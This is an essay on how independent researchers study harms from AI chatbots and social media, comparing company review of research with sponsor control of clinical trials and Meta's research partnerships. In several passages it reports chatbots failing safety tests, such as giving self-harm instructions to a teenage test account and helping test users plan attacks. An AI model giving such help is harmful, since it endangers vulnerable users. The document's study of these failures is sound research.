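A survey of randomly chosen people can avoid most of this bias. The Pew Research Center asked 1,458 American teenagers about chatbots and found that 64% had used one and 28% did so every day, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Figures like these help researchers estimate the total number of users, which collections of bad cases don't include.

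Surveys are much worse at counting rare harms. About 930 of the teenagers Pew surveyed had used a chatbot. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, only one or two of them would show signs of suicidal planning to ChatGPT in a given week, and they might not admit it to a pollster. A survey would need tens of thousands of respondents to study such people. It would still miss those who had died, and it would depend on respondents' own views of whether the chatbot had made things worse.

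Doctors can study a single patient in great detail. In 2025 Eichenberger and colleagues at the University of Washington described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning and arrived at hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. Blood tests and an examination established the injury far better than any chat log could, but the doctors did not have his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, its answer mentioned bromide, which makes his story plausible but does not show what ChatGPT had told him. The company could in principle look up the chat if the patient agreed and it still had a copy.

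### Collected incident reports

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, much as aviation authorities collect reports of near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts reports about any company's system. Such collections are especially useful for recording harm to people who never used the product, such as someone whose files an AI agent deleted. These people have no chat history to donate and wouldn't appear in a survey of users.

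However, a database includes only the cases that someone notices, attributes to AI and reports. If reports double in the month after a famous lawsuit, the product may have become more dangerous, or more families may have thought to check a phone. Databases also define harm differently, so researchers can't just add up their totals. Some people also have good reasons to stay silent, and Longpre and colleagues found that only 3 of the 12 reporting systems they compared allowed anonymous reports.

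Reporting to the company is not a reliable substitute. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tried that too, and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have acted on some of those reports without replying, but the sender couldn't know.

### Documents from lawsuits

Unlike these methods, lawsuits sometimes show what a company knew, because a court can order it to hand over internal messages that it would never give a researcher. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents from a case brought by New Mexico. The documents showed that safety staff had objected to companion chatbots that could have romantic or sexual conversations with young users. In August the court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including some that involve chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

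Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. Parties to a lawsuit nearly always do this, since each side files what helps it. An employee's warning about a danger may be the only one, or one of hundreds. The public usually can't tell, because the other documents stay under seal or never leave the lawyers' offices. User data disclosed in a lawsuit is usually also unavailable to outside researchers. A court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised chats to the news organisations suing it over copyright, but their lawyers can't share them with a psychologist who studies delusions.

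Many cases also settle before any documents become public. Researchers who wait for a lawsuit no longer depend on OpenAI to choose the questions, but they depend on lawyers to choose them instead.

### When "unrepresentative" is a fair objection

Companies respond to unwelcome studies by pointing to improvements and safeguards or by disputing the tests. After CCDH's 2025 test, OpenAI told CBS News that its work on sensitive conversations was continuing. When CCDH tested whether ten chatbots would help teenagers plan attacks, Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems, Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models, and Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers. OpenAI disputed a test by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which 450 prompts produced two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

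When a company responds to a study by saying that it has since released a newer model, it is often correct. In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute found weaknesses in OpenAI's parental controls, but it tested them before ChatGPT for Teens came out, so its results don't show how that product performs. But if this response were always sufficient, most studies could be dismissed, because companies release models faster than most researchers can publish. Newer models also aren't always safer, as CCDH's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o shows. A company that gives this response should be willing to say what changed and let someone repeat the test.

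The more common complaint is that the testers didn't behave like real users. This is a strong objection to treating CCDH's 82% as the risk to an ordinary teenager. It also somewhat weakens the results on parental alerts. Common Sense Media's testers reported that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history, so using accounts that were a day or so old may have made the system look worse than it usually is. But two of CCDH's new accounts did trigger alerts, and every family starts with a newly linked account.

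The objection fails when the researchers claim only that something can happen. If a company says that its product won't give a 13-year-old instructions for self-harm, one clear counterexample shows that it sometimes does. The objection is also weak when the behaviour is unusual but the company built the safeguard for users who behave that way. For example, most teenagers never tell a chatbot that they want to die, but the alerts exist for the few who do.

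A company usually has the data that would settle a dispute about how often something happens. OpenAI could count how many linked teenage accounts its system flags in a month, how many of those chats its reviewers read, and how many parents they contact. It already publishes some figures about teenagers; according to Chakarian, it released its first report on teen use in October 2026. To estimate how many dangerous conversations the system misses, OpenAI would also have to let someone check a sample of the chats it didn't flag, which raises the privacy problems that data clean rooms are meant to solve.

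The four accounts in CCDH's test raise no such problem, because the children are invented and the researchers own the accounts. With CCDH's agreement, OpenAI could publish what its system flagged on each account, when a reviewer saw it, and why the American and Canadian parents heard nothing.

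## Does company review change what is published? Evidence from clinical trials

AI companies have reviewed outsiders' drafts for only a few years, and most of the evidence about how this affects what is published comes from evaluators such as METR, who report that their own conclusions survived review. Drug companies have reviewed drafts for decades. A company that sponsors a clinical trial is in much the same position as an AI company that shares its data with researchers. It owns the product, pays for the study and often holds the data. The doctors who run the trial mostly work for universities and hospitals and want to publish, while the company wants to sell the drug. Lawsuits, inquiries and a regulator's files have exposed a good deal of how drug companies and these doctors deal with each other.

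### Betty Dong and Synthroid

In 1987 Flint Laboratories wanted proof that Synthroid, its brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, was better than rival versions. It approached Betty Dong, a pharmacy researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who had published a letter the year before favouring brand-name products. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997) describes what followed. Rennie was a deputy editor of JAMA, the medical journal that eventually published Dong's study, so he was involved in the dispute himself.

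Under the contract that Dong signed in May 1988, all the data was confidential, and she could not publish or release it "without written consent from Flint Laboratories, Inc". The clause set no time limit and did not require the company to give a reason. It broke the university's rules, which allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment and another 60 if it wanted to file a patent. But UCSF did not generally require a central office to check such contracts until 1993, and nobody noticed the violation.

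Dong's team gave patients Synthroid and three other preparations in random order, each for at least six weeks, and measured the hormones in their blood. By the end of 1990 the team had found that the four products were bioequivalent, meaning they delivered about the same amount of the drug at about the same rate. The team calculated that Americans could save $356 million a year by switching to the alternatives.

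Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It complained to the university about scores of alleged flaws, but two university investigations found only minor problems. Dong's team also made numerous changes to the manuscript to accommodate Boots, so the company influenced the text without using its veto. Rennie doesn't list the changes, so we can't tell whether they corrected the paper or softened it.

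JAMA accepted the paper and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it twelve days before. A university lawyer had earlier reassured her that such clauses had never stopped anyone from publishing, but a new lawyer now told her that UCSF would not defend the authors if Boots sued. Boots was about to sell its drug business, which the German company BASF bought that March for $1.4 billion. Later that year, company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data in a journal where their lead author was an associate editor. They reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge her team.

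The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. In November, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the company had broken the law in promoting Synthroid and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll, the BASF subsidiary that now owned the drug, then agreed to stop blocking the paper. JAMA published it in April 1997 with the same content as the 1995 proofs.

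The veto therefore changed nothing in the final text, but it kept the finding from doctors for more than six years. Boots may have had a scientific point among its many complaints. Rennie concedes that some clinicians might reasonably want more than bioequivalence before switching a patient from one product to another. That was a good reason for the company to publish a reply, as Knoll did in the same issue of JAMA, but it didn't justify blocking the study.

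### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a pill that removes the iron that builds up in patients who need regular transfusions. The Canadian drug company Apotex sponsored the work. The most detailed account is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), by a committee of inquiry that the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) set up. The association had supported Olivieri, so the report might favour her, but the committee quotes the contracts at length and criticises her for signing two of them.

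| Olivieri's contract with Apotex | Work covered | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | Randomised trial against the standard drug | Apotex must approve any publication, and findings stay secret until a year after the contract ends |
| June 1995 | Advice on an international safety trial | Apotex must consent but may not refuse unreasonably, and findings stay secret for three years afterwards |
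| October 1995 | Long-term trial of patients already on deferiprone | No confidentiality clause |

In early 1996 Olivieri saw in the long-term trial that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, which could let iron damage their organs. She told Apotex that she had to warn the patients in both Toronto trials. Apotex disputed her reading of the data, but the hospital's ethics board agreed that she had to inform the patients. On 24 May 1996 Apotex ended both trials and threatened her with legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk.

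The committee concluded that Apotex had no contractual basis for making this threat about the long-term trial. The contract for that trial contained no secrecy clause and replaced any earlier agreement about the same patients. Under the trial's protocol, the plan for how researchers will run a study, Apotex could review drafts but not block them. Yet these terms played no part in the dispute.

Olivieri informed her patients anyway and presented her results at a scientific meeting. In 1997 she identified another possible risk, liver scarring, and warned patients and regulators despite further threats. CAUT found that neither the hospital nor the university effectively supported her until 1999. The university was discussing a large donation from Apotex for much of that time.

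An earlier review commissioned by the hospital blamed Olivieri, but Ontario's medical regulator cleared her and called her conduct "commendable". The FDA approved deferiprone in 2011, but only for patients whose other treatments had failed. Olivieri and Apotex did not reach a final settlement until 2014 (Schafer 2020, *Institutional conflict of interest*).

Apotex may have sincerely believed that she had misread the data. But the committee concluded, rightly it seems, that patients in a trial are entitled to hear about a risk as soon as the investigator has reasonable grounds to suspect it, even if other experts disagree. Otherwise they can't make an informed decision about whether to continue. The same would apply if a researcher running an experiment on live chatbot users began to see signs of harm.

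The 1993 trial also shows why outsiders need to see the contract. The ethics board approved a protocol that let Apotex review publications but not prevent them. The board did not review the contract, which gave Apotex a veto over publication. Even a careful check by the university might not have helped, because its policy at the time allowed sponsors to delay publication for 12 months. The university announced a stricter policy in 2001.

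A better contract may not prevent a dispute, but it puts the researchers in a stronger position. In 2000 the company Immune Response brought a $7 million legal action against UCSF after researchers there published negative results about its experimental AIDS vaccine. The researchers had refused to let the company insert its own statistical analysis, and the company had withheld some of the data. This time the university contested the claim, arguing that its contract permitted publication.

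### How common the clauses are

Rennie and the Toronto committee wrote about these two cases because they went badly wrong. Several groups then examined larger numbers of contracts and protocols to find out how often companies had similar powers.

Kevin Schulman's team at Duke University surveyed 108 American medical schools between November 2001 and January 2002 about their agreements for trials run at several hospitals. At the typical school, only 1% of agreements guaranteed that the final report's authors could see all the data, and fewer than 1% guaranteed publication, according to Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* (2002). The team compared the agreements with standards that medical editors had issued only weeks earlier, so the schools had had little time to comply. Also, a company can't necessarily prevent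 publication just because the contract doesn't guarantee it.

In 2005 Michelle Mello and colleagues reported which terms administrators at 107 medical schools would accept in clinical trial contracts with sponsors. More than 85% would refuse to let a sponsor decide whether to publish. However, half would let the sponsor draft the paper, and about a quarter would let it insert its own statistical analyses, so a sponsor may be able to influence what is published without the right to block it.

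*Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined archived protocols for 44 company-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of the trials, the sponsor either owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 had other constraints. None of the published trial reports mentioned these constraints. The BMJ reported that the team worked in Denmark because it could not get access to protocols in the UK.

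The largest of these studies, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393, or 86%, gave the company a right to block publications or at least to review them. The wording was often too ambiguous to separate the two, so the study combined them. This makes the 86% much less alarming, because it counts a company with 30 days to send comments the same as one with a veto.

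Kasenda and colleagues also compared the protocols with the papers that followed. In 25 papers whose protocols they could check, the authors implied that they had been free to publish, but 18 of those protocols restricted publication. Some companies may have dropped the restriction in a later contract, but a reader can't safely rely on such a statement without seeing the agreement.

These studies show what companies were allowed to do, but little about how often they did it. Rennie cites a survey with slightly more direct evidence. Of about 2,100 life scientists at universities, 410 had delayed publishing results by more than six months, and 28% of those (about 5% of everyone surveyed) had done so to slow the spread of unwelcome results. The survey doesn't show how many of the delays came from sponsors and how many from the scientists themselves.

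### What the regulator saw and what doctors read

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the FDA the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. Researchers can therefore use the FDA's files to measure how far the published record differs from the full one. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used the files on 12 antidepressants to identify 74 trials, and then searched the medical journals for each of them.

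The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main measure, and the other 36 negative or doubtful. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that journals published 37 of the positive trials, while 22 of the others were not published and 11 were published as if they had succeeded.

| | FDA files | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 51 |
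| Apparently positive | 38 (51%) | 48 (94%) |
| Apparently negative or doubtful | 36 (49%) | 3 (6%) |

A doctor who read every published paper would have thought that antidepressants succeeded in nearly all trials, when they succeeded in about half. The drugs also looked more effective than they were. The effect size is the difference in average improvement between the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients vary). It was about 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is roughly a third larger. The distortion varied by drug. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the FDA's figure was 10% below the published one for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% below it for nefazodone.

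*Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the 74 trials had no paper of their own, but that 23 of these appeared in articles that combined several trials. Those articles mostly addressed other questions and rarely reported the original negative results, so those results were still very hard to find.

Published summaries can also misrepresent a trial's results. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed a larger set of 105 trials. Of the 15 negative trials that journals reported as negative, five had a summary that still concluded the treatment worked. A company reviewer could do this kind of damage without changing any numbers, by asking only for a more balanced summary.

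Turner's comparison is the best evidence that the published record on a product can mislead, but it is only indirect evidence about company review. The companies ran these trials themselves, so they could leave one unpublished without needing a veto over outside researchers. Journals may also have rejected some of the negative papers. Still, the comparison shows that checking published papers, however strictly, can miss most of the problem. An AI evaluator could truthfully report that the company changed nothing in the evaluator's published studies, and readers would still need to know how many studies the evaluator had never published.

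### The reforms and how well they work

In 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose standards more than 500 journals used, told researchers to avoid agreements that limited their access to the data or their ability to analyse and publish it. Editors could decline a paper if the sponsor had controlled the authors' right to publish. Some universities set a time limit on company review, such as the 30 days in the University of California's rules, so that companies could point out errors and protect patents but could not delay publication indefinitely.

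These rules protect a paper only if someone writes it, and some trials are never written up. From 2005, the editors therefore required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling patients. The entry names the main outcome, so outsiders can notice if the results are never published or if the paper emphasises a different outcome. A US law of 2007 also required companies and universities to post the results of many trials on a public website, whether or not a journal publishes them.

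Reporting has improved since then. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), up from about a tenth for the older drugs. The published effect size was too high by 0.05, half the earlier error. The reforms probably helped, but some of these trials predated the new rules, and four drugs of one kind are a small sample.

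Selective publication also persisted. Of the seven trials of vilazodone, one of the four newer drugs, the FDA judged two positive and five negative. Only the two positive trials were published in journals.

Companies have been slower to give up contractual control. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, obtained documents for 42 trials that Danish committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. Companies restricted publication in 29 of the 32 trials that they fully sponsored. Researchers in about a third of all 42 trials had to comply with the sponsor's comments, which in effect gave the sponsor a right of approval. The forms that patients signed didn't mention these restrictions. Paludan-Müller's team had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so it can't share its detailed data.

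Compliance with the US results law was also patchy in the last large count. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in 2020 that only 41% of more than 4,000 trials had posted their results within the one-year deadline, and 64% had posted them at all. The FDA had not yet fined anyone. The requirement still helps because outsiders can identify the trials whose results are missing.

### Giving the data to an intermediary

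A company can also hand its data to someone else and let them choose who analyses it. The best-known example is the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, which began with the medical device maker Medtronic. Medtronic sold Infuse, a bone-growth protein that surgeons use to fuse vertebrae. In 2011 a group of spine specialists argued that Medtronic-sponsored trials had seriously understated Infuse's complications.

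Medtronic responded by giving Yale the patient-level data from its trials and $2.5 million to pay for a review. Yale chose two teams, at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University, which analysed the data separately and published in 2013. The York team found that Infuse fused more spines than a graft of the patient's own bone, but that the extra reduction in pain was too small to matter clinically. The Oregon team found no proven clinical advantage, and concluded that early papers had misrepresented both the benefits and the harms. Too few patients developed cancer to settle whether the product caused it.

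This was a much better arrangement than the ones Dong and Olivieri worked under. Medtronic paid for the review but didn't pick the analysts, and because there were two teams, readers could see which conclusions depended on one team's judgment. YODA later took on trial data from other companies, including Johnson & Johnson, which let Yale decide who could use its data.

An AI company could do something similar with its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. It could give an intermediary a sample of conversations in a secure data room, and the intermediary could appoint two teams to repeat the count. Chats are harder to make anonymous than trial records, so the teams would need tighter controls than YODA's. The intermediary would also depend on the company to draw the sample fairly. Medtronic agreed to this only after a public scandal, so other companies probably won't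 volunteer before they are in trouble.

### Trial contracts and AI contracts compared

| Term | Drug trials | AI agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Right to block publication | Dong's contract, with no time limit; Apotex's 1993 contract, until a year after it ended | OpenAI's testing contract, with no published deadline for a decision; Anthropic has no veto over METR's embedded staff |
| Time limit on review | 30 days at the University of California, plus 60 for a patent | 30 business days under the EU code, except in rare cases |
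| Length of secrecy | One or three years after Apotex's contracts ended | Two years after disclosure in an OpenAI agreement, longer for trade secrets |
| Control of the data | Sponsor owned it in 19 of 32 fully sponsored Danish trials; ownership unclear in the rest | Company holds the logs; OpenAI's testing terms also make the tester's own work confidential |
| Disclosure of the terms | Most papers omit them | METR describes them in its reports |

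OpenAI's approval clause is closer to the contract Dong signed in 1988 than to the rules her university already had. A medical journal that followed the editors' 2001 standard could refuse a paper written under such a clause. METR relied on an informal understanding about the purpose of OpenAI's review. Dong also had informal reassurance, but it lasted only until the company that owned the contract was up for sale and the university changed its lawyer. Even an evaluator who trusts the people now at an AI company should get the limits of the company's review in writing.

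METR's openness about its contracts and redactions compares well with practice in medicine. Peter Gøtzsche told The Hospitalist that redactions made the trial protocols his team received "rather useless" for assessing the studies' ethics or for checking against later papers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A clinical trial's protocol fixes the treatment, the patients and the main outcome in advance. Synthroid was still on sale when Dong's paper came out, so doctors could use a result from 1990 in 1997. But a chatbot may change several times during a four-week study, so AI researchers need much shorter review periods than drug researchers do. They should also record which version they tested and when, though many can identify the version only if the company tells them.

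AI also has no equivalent of the FDA's files, which let Turner count the missing trials. Researchers can sometimes get such files from regulators. *Health Canada Ordered to Release Clinical Trial Information to Researcher*, by the law firm Bereskin & Parr, describes an order requiring the Canadian regulator to release trial data without confidentiality restrictions. An AI company can sell a chatbot without showing any regulator its studies of how it affects users in crisis, so nobody outside the company knows how many such studies exist or what they found.

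AI researchers are better off in one respect, because another group could repeat many blocked tests of a public chatbot using ordinary accounts. Repeating Dong's trial would have required patients, doctors and a good deal of money.

### How to test the effect on AI research

METR or its staff have said that company review did not change the conclusions of three reports, two reviewed by OpenAI and one by Anthropic. These statements are welcome but weak evidence. If company review changed the conclusions of one report in ten, there would still be about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that the conclusions of three reports would all be unchanged. A sample would need 29 reports to have a 95% chance of including at least one whose conclusions changed. The reports would also need to come from many evaluators, because those who are frank about their contracts may also be the best at resisting pressure.

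Researchers could collect better evidence by depositing each draft with a neutral archive before the company sees it. People who don't know which version is which could then score how serious a risk the draft and the published report each describe. The archive could publish the scores without releasing the confidential text. If each study were also listed in a public register as soon as the researchers and the company signed an agreement, readers could see how many studies are never published.

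Neither method would detect what authors leave out of the first draft because they know the company will read it. To measure that, a company could give up its right to approve a randomly chosen half of the studies it supports, tell the researchers at the start, and give both groups the same data and money. If the researchers without company review regularly reported more serious harms, the review would be the most likely reason for the difference.

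## Does access survive unwelcome findings? Evidence from social media research

A company that has given up the right to block a paper can still refuse the researchers' next request for data. Drug trials provide little evidence on how often this happens, because a trial is over once the researchers have their result. Social media researchers need access for years because the platforms keep changing, and they were asking companies for it long before chatbots became a concern. Companies have generally let researchers publish unwelcome findings from joint studies. They have been much less willing to keep access open for long, or to tolerate researchers who collected data without permission.

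### Social Science One

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic who had made a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed the app, and at the time Facebook also let such apps collect data on users' friends. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing the data on.

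Days later, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford began designing Social Science One, a research partnership with Facebook. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) describes a standoff in which academics who consult for a company can see everything but need its approval to publish, while outsiders can publish freely but see very little.

Their solution was to split the work between two groups. A few senior academics would sign non-disclosure agreements, learn what data Facebook had, and give up the right to publish from it. They would then run an open, peer-reviewed competition to choose which other academics received data. The winners could publish whatever they found. Facebook had no right to review or approve their drafts, according to *Gary King instrumental in developing new model for academic collaboration with industry*, from IQSS,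 King's institute at Harvard. Eight charitable foundations with different political leanings paid for the research, so nobody depended on Facebook for money.

Facebook kept some control. It helped choose the two co-chairs, agreed on the general topic, and could object to a project that would break the law, expose private or proprietary information, or interfere with a lawsuit. It also described the research as "entirely prospective", concerned with upcoming elections. This seems to leave out its role in the 2016 US election, which had angered many people. King and Persily accepted such limits because they thought no company would share data otherwise. In return, Social Science One had a duty to tell the public if Facebook broke the agreement.

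Social Science One's founders expected data in about two months, but it took twenty. Facebook said it needed the time to protect users' privacy. In August 2019 the foundations funding the project gave Facebook until the end of September to deliver, and then began to wind down their support. That December the co-chairs and their European advisers complained publicly, as the project's design allowed. The main dataset came out two months later, so the complaint may have helped, but Social Science One could not make Facebook hurry.

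infoDOCKET's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset Now Available For Academic Research* reports that the dataset covered 38 million web links that people had shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019, and contained over 10 trillion numbers. Researchers could see roughly how many people of a given age group, country and sex had viewed or clicked on each link.

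### Noise, thresholds and a large mistake

The counts were only rough because Facebook had added random noise to them, using a method called differential privacy. The aim is to publish a table that would look almost the same with or without any one piece of personal data. Suppose that *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ only in one protected item, such as one person's record or a single click. Let *M* be the process that adds the noise. The standard definition requires that, for any set of possible results *S*,

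Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ.

Here ε measures how much privacy people lose, and δ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

The noise barely affects large counts but makes small ones useless. If its standard deviation were 1,000 views, that would be 0.1% of the count for a link with a million views, but 20 times the count for a link with 50 views from older women in one country. Researchers can add up many small counts so that the errors partly cancel, but the error shrinks slowly relative to the total. For 10,000 such links, the true total would be 500,000 views, and the noise would have a standard deviation of 1,000 × √10,000 = 100,000 views, still 20% of the total.

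The threshold of 100 public shares, which also protected privacy, distorted the data in subtler ways. Popular links aren't typical of what people share, and by one estimate the threshold could make fake news look up to four times as common as it was. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* reports that the number of links in the dataset rose and fell in almost the same pattern across 46 very different countries. The likely cause was a change in how Facebook ranked posts, which affected how many links reached 100 shares. A researcher could easily have mistaken this for a change in people's behaviour.

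Then, in September 2021, Facebook announced that it had left about half of its American users out of the data. Allen and colleagues' addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* explains that these were the users whose political leanings Facebook couldn't detect. This was worse than losing half the sample at random, because people who ignore politics probably read different things from people who follow it. By then researchers had been using the data for two years in numerous studies of misinformation (Alba, 2021, *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*).

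Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino caught the error by comparing the dataset with a report that Facebook had just published about its most popular posts. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* quotes the company blaming "a technical error". There is no evidence that the error was deliberate. But Social Science One's senior academics were supposed to vouch for the data, and neither they nor Facebook had noticed the problem. Cody Buntain, one of the researchers, told the New York Times that they "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data" (quoted in Werdmuller, 2021).

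### The 2020 election studies

For the 2020 US election, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) tried working with academics directly. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the 17-member outside team. The team and Meta's researchers ran experiments on users who had agreed to take part.

The terms were much better than those in most contracts that drug and AI companies have used. Facebook (2020) promised that the team would register its hypotheses in advance, publish in free-to-read journals, and share de-identified data so others could check the results. Facebook paid the participants, but the academics took no money from it and did not need its approval to publish, as Bloomberg's Kurt Wagner (2020) reported. The lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text.

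Meta had more influence over the questions and the data. The two sides chose four topics together. Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* lists them as polarisation, political participation, knowledge and misperceptions, and trust in democratic institutions. Only Meta's staff could work with the raw data, so the academics depended on them to find out what Meta had recorded and what could be tested.

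The four best-known experiments changed or removed people's feeds and then surveyed them about politics.

| What the team changed | Participants | What happened | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of Meta's ranking, for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | People spent less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content | None detected |
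| No reshared posts for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook | People saw less political news and knew less about current events | None detected |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources for three months | About 23,000 on Facebook | People saw less uncivil language and more from the other side | None detected |
| Account switched off for six weeks before the election | About 20,000 on Facebook and 16,000 on Instagram | People took less part in politics, mostly online | Close to zero |

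The first three papers came out in July 2023, nearly three years after the election. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. The academics disagreed with how Meta presented the results, according to Tech Policy Press, and there was also a dispute over the cover of Science, which published most of the papers.

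Clegg's sentence is close to what the experiments found, but it is easy to read too much into it. Few Americans were likely to change their minds in the last weeks of a bitter campaign. Each experiment also changed the feeds of only a small group while everyone around them kept their usual feeds, so it couldn't show what would happen if Meta changed the feed for the whole country. A fourth paper published that July was less favorable to Meta. It used data on 208 million American users and found that conservatives and liberals saw very different political news. Most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false circulated in a part of Facebook with an almost entirely conservative audience.

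Meta did let the team publish unwelcome results. In 2025 a paper from the project reported that people who left Facebook for six weeks before the election scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. For Instagram the difference was 0.04. These effects are small, but they come from a randomised experiment on the mental health of Meta's users, and no AI company has published anything comparable for its own product. The MIT trial with OpenAI had no group that stopped using ChatGPT.

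### "Independence by permission"

The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who sat in on meetings for years and could publish what he thought. Other companies should copy this arrangement. He judged the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, and the university's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views* reports that he thought Meta had mostly kept its promises.

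Yet he didn't think the project was a good model for others. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, he discussed his conclusion that the team had "independence by permission from Meta". The academics could publish freely, but only on topics Meta had agreed to let them study, using data Meta's staff had prepared.

In an example Wagner gives, Meta's researchers expected the experiments on people's feeds to show small effects, and they pushed to finish those papers first. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner said this could be read as an attempt to make the first big headline about the lack of harmful effects. A company can also have innocent reasons for finishing one paper before another, and the academics went along with the order. But nobody would have known about Meta's push from reading the papers, since Meta could influence which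 results the public heard first without changing the text.

In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues identified a more serious problem with the experiment that compared Meta's ranking with a simple list of the newest posts. Around the election, Meta had introduced emergency measures to limit false claims about voter fraud. In the middle of the experiment, these measures cut the share of misinformation in people's ordinary feeds by about a quarter, so the ranked feed looked better than it would have in normal times. Meta had announced some of the measures, but the paper on the experiment did not account for them.

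The researchers replied that their results described the feed as it was during the study, and that they had already warned that a different algorithm might give different results. That is a fair defence of the experiment, which compared two groups over the same weeks, but it doesn't help readers who took the paper as evidence about Facebook's usual ranking. Nobody can repeat the test on the usual feed unless Meta agrees. Munger, in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, argues more broadly that platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate such studies.

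Meta's promises covered only one election, so when the project ended, the academics had no right to repeat the experiments at the next one, however well the first round had gone.

### The Ad Observatory

Other researchers at New York University had meanwhile been collecting data without Facebook's help. Their project, the Ad Observatory, asked volunteers to install a browser extension called Ad Observer. The extension copied the ads Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanations of why they were seeing each one. The team could use this data to study who was paying to reach which voters.

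In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Clark (2021) gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*: the extension broke Facebook's ban on automated data collection, or scraping, avoided its detection systems, and gathered information about people who had never agreed to take part. According to Clark, Facebook had warned the team before the launch, told it to stop by 30 November 2020, and offered it a larger official dataset on ad targeting in the 2020 election. Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order".

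That order came from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had fined Facebook $5 billion after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Two days after the accounts closed, Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). He hoped that Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". By then, Facebook had conceded that the researchers had violated its own terms rather than the order, though it had written those terms in response to the order (ITPro, *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*).

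The claim about people who hadn't consented was also weak. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code twice before recommending it. Mozilla's *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* reports that the extension collected ads and details of how advertisers had targeted them, but no personal posts or information about friends. The people who hadn't agreed were mainly advertisers, and Damon McCoy, one of the researchers, told Security Boulevard (*Facebook Vs. NYU and Transparency*, 2021) that they had consented to make their ads public.

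Facebook's best argument was that it had offered other data, but that dataset covered only the 2020 election and included only ads that Facebook had recognised as political. The volunteers' data could also reveal political ads that Facebook had missed.

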